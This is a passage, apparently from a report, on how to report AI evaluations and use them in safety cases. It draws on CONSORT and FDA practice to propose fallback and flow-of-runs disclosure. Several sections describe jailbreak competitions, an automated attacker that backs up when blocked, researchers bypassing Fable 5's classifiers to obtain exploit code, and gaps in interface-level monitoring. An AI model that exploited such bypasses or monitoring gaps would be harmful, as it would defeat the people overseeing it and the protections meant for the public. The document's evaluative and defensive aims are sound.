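Readers can reweight a score, or recalculate it under another scoring rule, only if the evaluator publishes enough counts. Medical journals had a similar problem in the 1990s, when many clinical trial reports didn't explain how researchers had assigned patients to treatments or what had happened to patients missing from the results. In 1996, a group of researchers and editors published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a randomised trial report should contain. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of what happened to the participants.

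### A protocol written before the run

Before the first patient enrols, researchers normally register a trial publicly and write a protocol that sets out the treatments, the main outcome and the planned analysis. If they later feature a different outcome because it looks better, readers can notice the switch by comparing the report with the protocol. CONSORT now has a section on open science, and its seven new items include data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest, according to the summary by the European clinical research network ECRIN, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025).

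An evaluation protocol can be much shorter than a trial's. It needs to specify the model snapshot, settings, harness, tasks, number of runs and permitted fallback models, and the score for a fallback, refusal or timeout. It also needs a rule for reruns, because an evaluator who decides case by case could rerun the failures and keep the passes, perhaps without meaning to.

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union describe preregistration as best practice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). In their version, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments, and draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the results table early can help evaluators notice that they haven't decided where to report fallbacks.

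Registration gives less protection when a developer tests its own model, because the developer can run a benchmark overnight under several protocols and then register the one that gave the best score. It is much harder for a drug company to run a large trial in secret and register it once the results look good. Registration is more convincing when it comes from an outside evaluator who received access on a known date.

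Evaluators may still need to adjust prompts and settings before the main run. The Network allows them to reword prompts to reduce refusals when estimating the upper limit of a model's ability, but they should do this on tasks separate from the scored ones. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. Keeping the scored tasks separate matters for fallbacks because rewording a prompt can change whether a classifier fires. If an evaluator tunes prompts on the scored tasks, the published fallback rate may be lower than the rate on new tasks of the same kind.

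### The flow of runs

The *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* starts with the number of people the researchers considered for the trial, then gives how many they excluded, with reasons, and how many they randomised. For each group, it shows how many people received the assigned treatment, how many did not, how many left or stopped early, and how many the researchers analysed. The *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* also covers the treatment as patients actually received it, including whether staff delivered it as intended, which it calls "fidelity".

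The equivalent for an AI evaluation follows the runs. In this invented example, the evaluator plans three runs on each of 100 tasks, with safeguards and fallback turned on:

| Stage | Count | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 120 | |
| Tasks excluded beforehand | 20 | 14 need internet access, 6 have faulty scoring scripts |
| Tasks selected | 100 | Three runs planned for each |
| Runs started | 308 | 300 planned, 8 replacements |
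| Named model produced every response | 230 | 184 passed |
| Handed over to the fallback model and finished | 44 | 22 passed |
| Refused, with no fallback answer | 16 | Counted as failures |
| Failed for technical reasons | 18 | 8 crashes on the evaluator's machine, 10 provider errors |
| Runs scored | 300 | 206 passed |

The four outcomes add up to the 308 runs started (230 + 44 + 16 + 18). Eight runs crashed on the evaluator's own machine. The evaluator replaced these, as the protocol allowed, and counted the ten provider errors as failures. That leaves 300 scored runs, and the headline score is 206 / 300, or 68.7%.

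A reader who has these counts can also calculate the score with fallback runs treated as failures (184 / 300, or 61.3%) and the pass rate on untouched runs (184 / 230, or 80%). The counts would also show whether the evaluator had discarded the refusals and provider errors as "invalid". Discarding them would have made the score 206 / 274, or 75.2%, and a reader given only the percentage could not have detected the exclusion.

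Some runs fit more than one row. Suppose three of the ten provider errors happened after a handover. Each run should appear only once in the flow, so these three stay in the technical row, because that is how they ended. The evaluator should also report that 47 of the 300 scored runs, or 15.7%, involved a fallback. Using only the 44 from the table would give 14.7%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for long agent tasks, where provider errors and handovers are both more common.

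Evaluators should take care when deciding whether to replace a run. If the agent crashed the evaluator's machine by filling the disk with temporary files, the crash is part of the agent's performance and should count as a failure.

When an evaluation compares several models, each needs its own column, as each treatment group has in CONSORT's diagram. A second model might score the same 68.7% without any fallbacks, and only the columns would show how the two results differ. Hopewell and colleagues also require the dates of recruitment and follow-up. The dates of the runs are at least as important for AI products, because a provider can change a classifier or system prompt at any time.

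### Sorting deviations

Even studies with a good protocol usually deviate from it in some way. ICH calls a protocol deviation important if it "might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy, and/or reliability of the study data", or the rights, safety or well-being of a participant. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted this definition in *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), which it still listed as a non-binding draft in August 2026.

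FDA's examples of important deviations include giving a patient the wrong treatment or the wrong dose. In an AI evaluation, these correspond to calling the wrong model snapshot and using the wrong reasoning effort. Failing to collect data for a main outcome is also important, but seeing a patient slightly outside the scheduled window usually isn't. FDA wants researchers to decide in the protocol which types of deviation will count as important, although they can update the list during the trial.

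Six deviations are likely to come up often in AI evaluations. The classes and remedies in this table are proposals that apply FDA's distinction to them:

| Deviation | Usual class | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The script called the wrong snapshot | Important | Rerun the affected runs |
| An alias moved to a new snapshot partway through | Important | Score the snapshots separately, or rerun everything on one of them |
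| The reasoning effort differed from the plan | Important | Rerun, or score by date if the planned setting no longer exists |
| The provider updated a classifier between runs | Important with safeguards on | Score by date and give both fallback rates. With that classifier off, only disclose |
| Runs timed out because the harness had the wrong limit | Depends on the number | Rerun, or only disclose if there are very few |
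| The evaluator excluded tasks after seeing results | Important | Publish the score with and without them |

An alias change is easier to handle if the evaluator has planned the order of the runs. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks with three attempts at each. If the harness finishes all three attempts at one task before starting the next, and the alias switches to a new snapshot after task 60, the old snapshot has results on the first 60 tasks and the new one on the last 40. Any difference between their scores may then come partly from the tasks. If the harness instead attempts every task once before starting the second attempts, and the alias switches after the first pass, each snapshot has results on all 100 tasks.

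After a classifier update, the evaluator usually can't return to the old version, because the provider has replaced it. Pooling results from before and after the update would give a score that describes neither version. On Mercor's debugging tasks, an evaluator who had done half of Fable 5's runs in June and half in July would have reported about 60%, although the score was about 70% in one month and 50% in the other.

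A timeout is an ordinary result unless the harness applied a limit that wasn't in the protocol, in which case it is a deviation. The evaluator should still count timeouts separately from wrong answers, since a provider's extra safety checks can cause a timeout.

Evaluators probably mislead themselves most easily by excluding tasks after the runs are finished. In the example above, suppose the evaluator finds faulty scoring scripts for another five tasks, which account for 15 runs, two of which passed. Dropping them raises the score from 68.7% to 71.6% (204 / 285). The exclusion may be justified, but evaluators tend to look for faults in the tasks a model failed and rarely check whether a pass was a mistake. They should apply the same checks to passed tasks and remove any faulty task from the results of every model they compare.

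If a deviation affected k of n runs, correcting it can change the score by at most k / n. Three timeouts in 300 runs can change the score by at most one percentage point, so disclosure is enough when the models are ten points apart. If 23 of the 300 runs used the wrong reasoning effort, correcting them could change the score by almost eight points, which is a good reason to rerun them.

But small deviations can add up. Four wrongly timed-out runs, five with an old system prompt and six with a missing tool make 15 affected runs, which could change the result by five points. The FDA expects companies to review their less important deviations and reclassify them if their number or type warrants it. When similar deviations recur, it wants the company or the investigator to look for a common cause.

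The FDA also notes that a deviation can affect a single participant, a whole trial site (as when a fridge is at the wrong temperature) or the entire study. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding levels are the run, the account or platform, and the whole evaluation. OpenAI rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex requests at the account level, so an evaluator who logged the rerouting as a problem with one run would have missed most of its effect.

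For drug trials, the FDA wants important deviations reported in three places. The main text of the study report discusses them, an appendix lists the affected participants by identifier, and the data files contain every deviation, important or not, with a field for its class. An evaluator could do the same with run identifiers. For the eight crashes in the example, the log entry would give the run identifiers, the date, the cause ("disk full, another job"), how the evaluator noticed, the class ("not important") and the action ("rerun once each, as the protocol allows").

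Some irregularities don't belong in the deviation log. The FDA gives the example of a missing signature on a list of staff duties, which needs fixing but isn't a deviation if the protocol never mentioned it. Logging such irregularities inflates the count and makes important deviations harder to find. A fallback that works as designed doesn't belong in the log either, because the flow of runs already includes it.

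FDA also advises writing protocols with reasonable flexibility, so that researchers don't need to depart from them. An evaluator can do this by naming the permitted fallback models and allowing one rerun after a crash. But a protocol that permits "whichever model the provider selects" is too flexible, because no change of model would count as a deviation, and the log would be empty however much the product changed during the test.

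### What existing AI standards require

STREAM, published in 2025 by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, initially those concerning chemical and biological threats. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, STREAM covers benchmarks and excludes randomised trials, and its criteria fall into six areas. Developers who follow it identify the model version they tested and the active safeguards. STREAM came out the year before Fable 5, so it unsurprisingly has no criterion for the fallback rate.

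The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary, with three parts on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, ten weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, and the Network's document still linked to the initial draft in July. Researchers at Princeton University argued in their comments that accuracy alone is not enough and that NIST should treat reliability as a main objective. Fallbacks illustrate their point, because a product can pass a task on one attempt and hand it to a weaker model on the next.

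In November, NIST published another draft, this time on studies of how much AI improves what people can do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence, is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

The Network's document, which builds on AI 800-2, has the most useful requirements for the configuration. It is the group's first best practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under its requirements, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. They should publish the reasoning effort with the results, and say whether the safeguards were on or off and why. They should also keep the full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers. When they find a problem,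 they should document it and decide whether to rerun the affected part.

For a product with fallbacks, "safeguards on" is too vague, because it could mean either that a fallback model answers flagged requests or that the API blocks them. The Network's guidance has no item for which model answered or how often a fallback occurred. It also excludes evaluations of agents, which have some of the highest fallback rates, although many of its practices apply to them, according to the Network.

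*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about deviations. Its 33 guidelines include registering the protocol, logging and justifying deviations as they happen, and publishing a CONSORT-style flow diagram. It warns that a provider may silently update a model during a study, and recommends keeping the same version throughout.

It also recommends measuring whether participants used the AI they were assigned, for instance by counting someone as compliant if they used it for more than 80% of tasks. That measure wouldn't detect a fallback. In a study of how much Fable 5 helps people with biology, a participant could select it for every task and count as compliant while Opus wrote half the answers. The researchers would then underestimate what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

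Inspect's logs and Schmalbach's proposed route receipts both have a place to record fallbacks. An evaluator who uses Inspect can publish the fallback rate with little extra work, but none of the standards above that are known to cover model versions requires evaluators to report it.

### A disclosure list

The list below combines the existing requirements with several new ones. "New" marks a proposal that goes beyond the standards discussed above.

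| What to disclose | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. The protocol, the date the evaluator fixed it, and any later changes | CONSORT, the Network |
| 2. The requested model, its version and the provider | The Network, STREAM |
| 3. Whether the requested name was a fixed snapshot, an alias or a router | Route receipts |
| 4. Every model that answered, and the share of runs each one took part in | New |
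| 5. Reasoning effort, prompts, tools and harness version | The Network |
| 6. The fallback model's own settings, and what it received at the handover | New |
| 7. Which safeguards were on, and why | The Network, STREAM |
| 8. The dates of the runs, with any known changes to the product in that period | CONSORT for the dates, the rest new |
| 9. The flow of runs, with reasons for every exclusion | Adapted from CONSORT |
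| 10. Fallbacks and refusals by topic, as a share of runs | New |
| 11. The scoring rule for fallbacks, refusals and errors, and the score under at least one other rule | ICH's estimand for the rule, the second score new |
| 12. Important deviations and what the evaluator did about them | ICH and FDA |
| 13. Who paid for the evaluation and who provided access to the model | CONSORT, *Principles and Guidelines* |

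Items 4, 9 and 11 are the most important, because a reader can't reconstruct them from anything else. If the provider doesn't reveal which model answered, the evaluator should write "unknown" for item 4, not 0%.

Some of this is too long for a leaderboard, but the leaderboard could give the essentials in two sentences and link to the rest. For the invented example, the two sentences would be "Model A, high effort, safeguards on, passed 68.7% of 300 runs. Model B took over in 47 runs, and counting those as failures gives 61.3%."

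Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may have a good reason to withhold part of item 10. A detailed breakdown of which biology questions triggered a classifier would show an attacker which ones did not. The evaluators could publish the total and give the breakdown to the developer and the relevant authorities. The total reveals very little that an attacker couldn't find out by trying.

### Whether reporting guidelines work

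The best-known evidence is a 2012 review by Turner and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. Reporting appeared better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means preventing the person who enrols patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Reports described it adequately in 45% of trials in endorsing journals and 22% in the others, so more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate description. The comparison can't show that CONSORT caused the difference. Journals with better editors may be more likely both to endorse it and to demand complete reports, and very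 few of the evaluations adjusted for such factors.

The usual objection to checklists is that people tick the boxes without changing what they write. Hair and colleagues (2019) found some support for this in an experiment at the journal PLOS ONE. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts about animal research either to the normal process or to a request for a completed checklist based on ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal studies. The request had no effect on full compliance with the guideline. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%, but no other item clearly improved.

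Enforcing reporting guidelines seems to improve reporting. In 2012, Hopewell and colleagues studied abstracts in five leading medical journals before and after CONSORT's guidance for abstracts was published. The two journals whose editors actively enforced the guidance began reporting about 1.5 more of nine commonly neglected items. The other three, which had no enforcement policy, showed no comparable increase. Five journals are a small sample, but the result fits the PLOS ONE experiment, where the journal asked for the checklist without checking that authors had followed it.

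No comparable evidence exists yet for AI evaluations. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research, and that some teams will find them demanding. It also argues against adopting only the convenient ones, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a preregistered plan offers little protection if the researchers can leave out some of the outcomes.

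That argument is weaker for the disclosure list, because reporting even one item can help. Vals AI's reports on Fable 5.1 included far fewer than the 13 items, but readers could calculate the third score from the reports' two scores and fallback counts.

Counts are also harder to fill in carelessly than yes-or-no boxes, because they have to add up. A flow of runs would probably have explained the conflicting figures for Fable 5 on *Agents' Last Exam*, either by accounting for all the refusals or by revealing a mistake. A harness could produce most of it automatically from its logs, and a leaderboard could reject any submission whose outcomes don't sum to the number of runs started.

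Such a check would catch careless errors, but an evaluator could still invent numbers that add up. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore distinguishes disclosing a practice from sharing the underlying material, and ranks independent verification above both. To verify an evaluation, an independent party would need the logs for each run and permission to repeat some of the runs. If a developer allows neither, readers have to trust the developer that its completed checklist is accurate.

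## Using the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluation's details matter most when someone uses it as such evidence. AI developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. Two of the arguments in these cards depend heavily on the system's configuration.

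An inability argument is that the model can't do a harmful task, such as writing a working exploit for a web browser. A safeguards argument is that the deployed system prevents users from getting that help, even if the model can provide it.

### Opposite errors from the same fallback

For an inability argument, the evaluator should test the weights with safeguards off, at high reasoning effort and with good tools. A low score is weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator tried hard to get a high one. The model also shouldn't refuse, so developers often use a "helpful-only" version, with the refusals trained out. For a safeguards argument, the evaluator should test the exact system that customers use, including its classifiers, system prompt and fallback model.

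In Anthropic's test of exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with safeguards off produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. If Fable 5 handed every attempt to Opus 4.8 at the start, it would score about 9%. That score would be misleading in an inability argument, because the model's success rate without the handover is about ten times higher. It would be the right score to use in a safeguards argument, where the handover is the protection under test. Testing with the fallback and classifiers off would instead give about 88% and make the product look far more dangerous than it is.

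Safeguards tests also need tasks that the model could complete without safeguards, because otherwise a failure might only show a lack of skill. Anthropic chose cyber tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, then built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages and go back a step whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57% of the tasks and Fable 5 to complete 5%. But someone blocked by Fable 5 can still ask Opus 4.8, so the result supports the claim that Fable 5 adds little to the help attackers could already get, not that attackers get no help.

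| | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't do it | The deployed system prevents it |
| Safeguards during the test | Off, with refusals trained out if possible | Exactly as in the product |
| Effort and tools | The strongest available | Everything a customer could use |
| Effect of a fallback | Hides the model's ability | Part of what the test measures |
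| Main gap | Better tools may later bring out more ability | Someone may steal the weights |

A developer who concedes that a model is dangerous can rely on safeguards alone. Anthropic notes it may then go into less detail about whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. But safeguards don't protect stolen weights. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by theft.

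### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

For each test, Anthropic chose whether to evaluate Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them, and labelled which one it used. The labels let a reader match each result to the argument it can support.

For biology, Anthropic tested two versions of Mythos 5. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the automated tests on known threats, the trials of how much the model helps people, and the red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It used the final version for the automated tests on novel threats and for an exercise in which biologists designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions, but expected their dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar".

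The missing comparison hardly matters for known weapons, because Anthropic would have made the same decision if the final model had been stronger. It assumed that Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and added safeguards against that risk.

Anthropic made an inability argument for novel weapons, but admitted that it was much less clear than for previous models. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. Much of the evidence for these weaknesses came from the earlier snapshot, so later training might have reduced them. The crop-disease exercise provides some reassurance because the final model showed the same lack of originality. But it also produced the strongest warning sign of any single test, since two of the three teams of general biologists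 outperformed all three teams with specialists. Running both versions on a shared set of tasks would have better shown whether the older results still applied.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off, which is the right evidence of what the weights can do. It published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards exploiting the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns.

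The claim about Fable 5 is an inference, and those 27 turns weaken it. Where fallback is on, Opus 4.8 would start from a stronger model's unfinished work. In the handoff experiment on SWE-bench Verified, weaker models did much better with such a start than alone. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's launch test, but that test blocked flagged requests instead of handing them over, so it doesn't show what Opus 4.8 could do with the unfinished work. Running the same tasks with fallback on would test this.

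Much of the testing for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, used a different model in place of Fable 5. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Two worked on particular tasks, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would work on most or all tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

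Zero successes in 2,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If attempts are independent, this result is compatible with a success rate of about 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and differ in skill.

The stand-in also used a different probe, the small detector that reads a model's internal activity and is Fable 5's first line of defence. Anthropic had to train a separate probe on Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains and tunes similar classifiers separately for each model because activity patterns differ between models. Success on Opus 4.8 is therefore helpful but indirect evidence about Fable 5.

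UK AISI tested the final launch safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks, and after about two more days they could sometimes get through several steps of a malicious agent task. They hadn't reliably gotten through a complete long task when Fable 5 launched, and testing was still going on. A safety case can use these results to claim that breaking the safeguards takes skilled people days of work, but not that the safeguards can't be broken.

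To assess behaviour, such as whether the model would sabotage research, Anthropic treated Fable 5 as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It had already assessed Opus 4.8, so it concentrated on Mythos 5. This approach covers each model alone but not the handover between them. Anthropic also ran some investigations of Fable with safeguards on, which provide more direct evidence about the product. There was later a hint that fallback slightly worsened Fable 5.1's behaviour, which is a reason to keep running these investigations.

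Results measured with safeguards on apply only to the product tested. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5 responded appropriately 88% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 96% of the time with the prompt for Anthropic's chat site. A developer who builds an app on the API can't rely on the 96% figure. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results in this part of the card a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and classifiers more often than models.

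### OpenAI's choices for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI makes similar distinctions, though it more often tests the model and its safeguards as separate layers.

| Subject | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6, August update | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | Earlier helpful-only snapshot and final Mythos 5 | Updated models at maximum effort | Astra, plus a helpful-only version for areas it refuses |
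| Cyber capability | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Near-final versions | Astra at several effort levels |
| Harmful requests | Mythos 5 without safeguards, Fable 5 with them | Model without system-level safeguards | Mostly the same, but with teen protections on for tests about under-18s |
| Jailbreaks | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Model alone | Model alone, then model with safeguards |

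Testing the model alone can show that it would behave well even if a classifier failed. But the scores can badly understate how safe the product is. On a set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models, Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology requests, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI left classifiers out of its jailbreak tests of both models. Customers using GPT-5.6 Sol also had to get past classifiers, so its 5.8% refusal rate is a poor measure of how much dangerous help they could get.

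SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra for both arguments. It measured capability on a pre-release version and a helpful-only version, with the production classifiers off. It then tested a configuration with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests.

The two companies' inability arguments also depend on how evaluators score refusals. In one biology test of the August GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported an extra score that counted every refusal as a success, a cautious choice because it assumes the model could have answered correctly. SecureBio took the per-protocol approach and dropped refused questions from Astra's virology scores, which could bias them in either direction. Testing a helpful-only version avoids the problem, but the extra training may reduce the model's skill. On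 a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which was still below its warning level of 0.60.

Even testing at maximum effort doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's capability. In the August document, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, tools or further training could bring out more. An inability argument therefore needs a margin between the score and the danger threshold.

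Astra no longer has that margin in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the Critical level, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI must therefore rely on safeguards and on the model's tendency to avoid causing harm.

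"The safeguards" also vary between customers. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and far fewer from approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue access, its completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, rises from 2.4% to 92%. A test on an ordinary account therefore provides almost no evidence about what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak account.

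Safeguards can also vary by interface. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause a conversation in many products. It doesn't apply this monitoring in the older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation. A safeguards argument needs a test for each type of access, or a reason why the least protected type is safe enough.

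### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

Approval applies to a particular configuration, and Fable 5's configuration changed soon after launch. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported on June 10, one day after the launch, that Anthropic had dropped its hidden limits on AI research. The system card's list of changes for June 11 includes the new description of the safeguard, but no new tests of it.

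Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

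Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier blocks that technique, but weaker evidence that it blocks variations. Even with the original technique, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. If so, the bypass defeated a safeguard without giving attackers a new ability. A safety case should distinguish bypasses like this from those that do give attackers a new ability.

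The new classifier strengthened one part of the argument but made other evidence out of date. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which fits the 19-point fall that Mercor measured on debugging tasks. The June scores for Mythos 5 still applied to the weights if Anthropic hadn't changed them, and Anthropic announced only a new classifier. The June competition results applied to the old classifier. They would carry over fully only if the new one blocked everything the old one did, and a retrained classifier may stop blocking some things as it starts blocking others.

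### Which evidence still applies after a change

The table gives a proposed minimum for common changes.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Capability tests with safeguards off | Known jailbreaks, a search for new ones, false alarms, fallback rates |
| New routing rule | Tests of each model alone | Each model's share of requests, harmful requests that might now reach a less safe model |
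| New fallback model | Tests of the named model's weights | Dangerous capabilities of the new fallback model, behaviour after a handover |
| New system prompt | Capability tests that didn't use the prompt | Harmful requests and long conversations in that product |
| New tools or harness | Tests of single answers without tools | Dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks with the new tools |
| New snapshot | Very little, without a comparison of the two snapshots | Capability, behaviour and safeguards, including any probe that reads the model's activity |

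A new fallback model is easy to overlook because the named model and its classifiers stay the same. Anthropic said at launch that flagged requests would go to "the most recent Claude Opus model", so the fallback could change with the next Opus release. The conclusion that Fable 5 offers no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 depends on Opus 4.8 being the fallback. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, so the safety case for biology needs evidence about what Opus 5 will do with them.

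Snapshots need the most retesting, and OpenAI's August update of GPT-5.6 shows how a developer might reduce the work. OpenAI ran the cyber tests on near-final versions and said it had added no training meant to improve cyber skills after that. It skipped the AI self-improvement tests because the updated Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version. It kept the July safeguards but retested whether the models refused dangerous biology and cyber requests.

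OpenAI also skipped one of three tests for the highest level of biological risk. The outcome depended on the majority of the tests, and the updated Sol from August had already scored below the warning level on two, with about 5% against a level of 30% and 13% against 90%, so the third couldn't change the outcome. But the skipped test, on predicting which modified virus shells assemble correctly, was the one where the July model had come closest to the warning level, scoring 0.529 against 0.600.

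A month later, OpenAI retired both of the tests it had relied on. In one, some model versions had worked out from a label in the test environment that each question had a single right answer. The other graded answers against a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory results. The August decision was probably still right, since Astra later scored only 0.528 on the skipped test. Still, the case shows that the reliability of a rule for skipping tests depends on the quality of the remaining tests.

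### Is retesting practical?

Developers can reasonably object that they can't repeat every test after every update. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in its first two months. The public jailbreak competition took around 1,000 hours of effort, and some biology trials needed teams of experts. Repeating all of this for each update would delay urgent fixes and leave users longer with a classifier that attackers already knew how to beat.

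Engineers in other safety-critical fields deal with this through change control. They agree in advance which changes are large enough to require new evidence, and match the amount of testing to the change. Anthropic already has one such threshold, since its policy requires a public risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those the company has analysed. Switching to a weaker classifier on the same model wouldn't meet that threshold, so safeguards need their own threshold.

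A provider updating a classifier could save a fixed set of harmful and harmless conversations and run the old and new versions on it. Experts would then need to read only the conversations where the verdict changed, starting with harmful ones that the new version allows. The provider should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested. If it instead compares each update with the one before, and accepts an increase of up to two percentage points in the share of harmful requests allowed, five updates that each add one point will all pass, even though the total increase is five points.

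This is a form of regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If the provider replays 300 independently chosen attacks and the classifier blocks them all, the provider can be 95% confident that the classifier blocks at least 99% of attacks of that kind. For ordinary use, OpenAI has a method that needs few resources. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last answer again, and estimated how often the answers would break its rules. The estimated rate for disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The method measures the model's own answers, without the classifiers around it, and may miss rare attacks.

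Regression tests can't find a problem nobody has seen before. OpenAI found no material regressions when it replayed old jailbreaks on Astra and its safeguards, but a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. A material change to a classifier should therefore prompt a short period of new attacks by people or automated systems that can adapt, as well as regression tests.

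Evidence also needs an expiry date, because it can become outdated even when the provider changes nothing. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Trajectory Labs, one of its outside testers, had a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Jailbreak results might reasonably expire after three months. Capability results might last somewhat longer, but they can also become outdated, because better tools can bring out more ability from the same weights.

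A serious new jailbreak should end the test result's validity period early. Anthropic has proposed judging severity by how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By those criteria, a jailbreak that produces only what Haiku 4.5 would write without one could wait for the next scheduled test.

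The provider has an incentive to call its changes minor, so someone else should hold some of the test cases and check that judgment. Anthropic has promised to let US government partners independently test the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new Fable 5 safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement gives no figures from those tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

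## Disclosure rules in law and regulation

Developers of the most capable models must now describe their safety testing by law, mainly under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. US consumer protection law also covers misleading claims about products in general. The disclosure provisions in the three AI laws don't mention routers or fallbacks, so whether a developer has to report them depends on broader terms such as "model" and "substantially modified".

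### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits them to keeping the documentation up to date and informing businesses that build on the model.

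The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers evaluations in more detail. A company that follows the chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. Copies with different tools or safeguards count as versions of one model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably be two versions of the same model.

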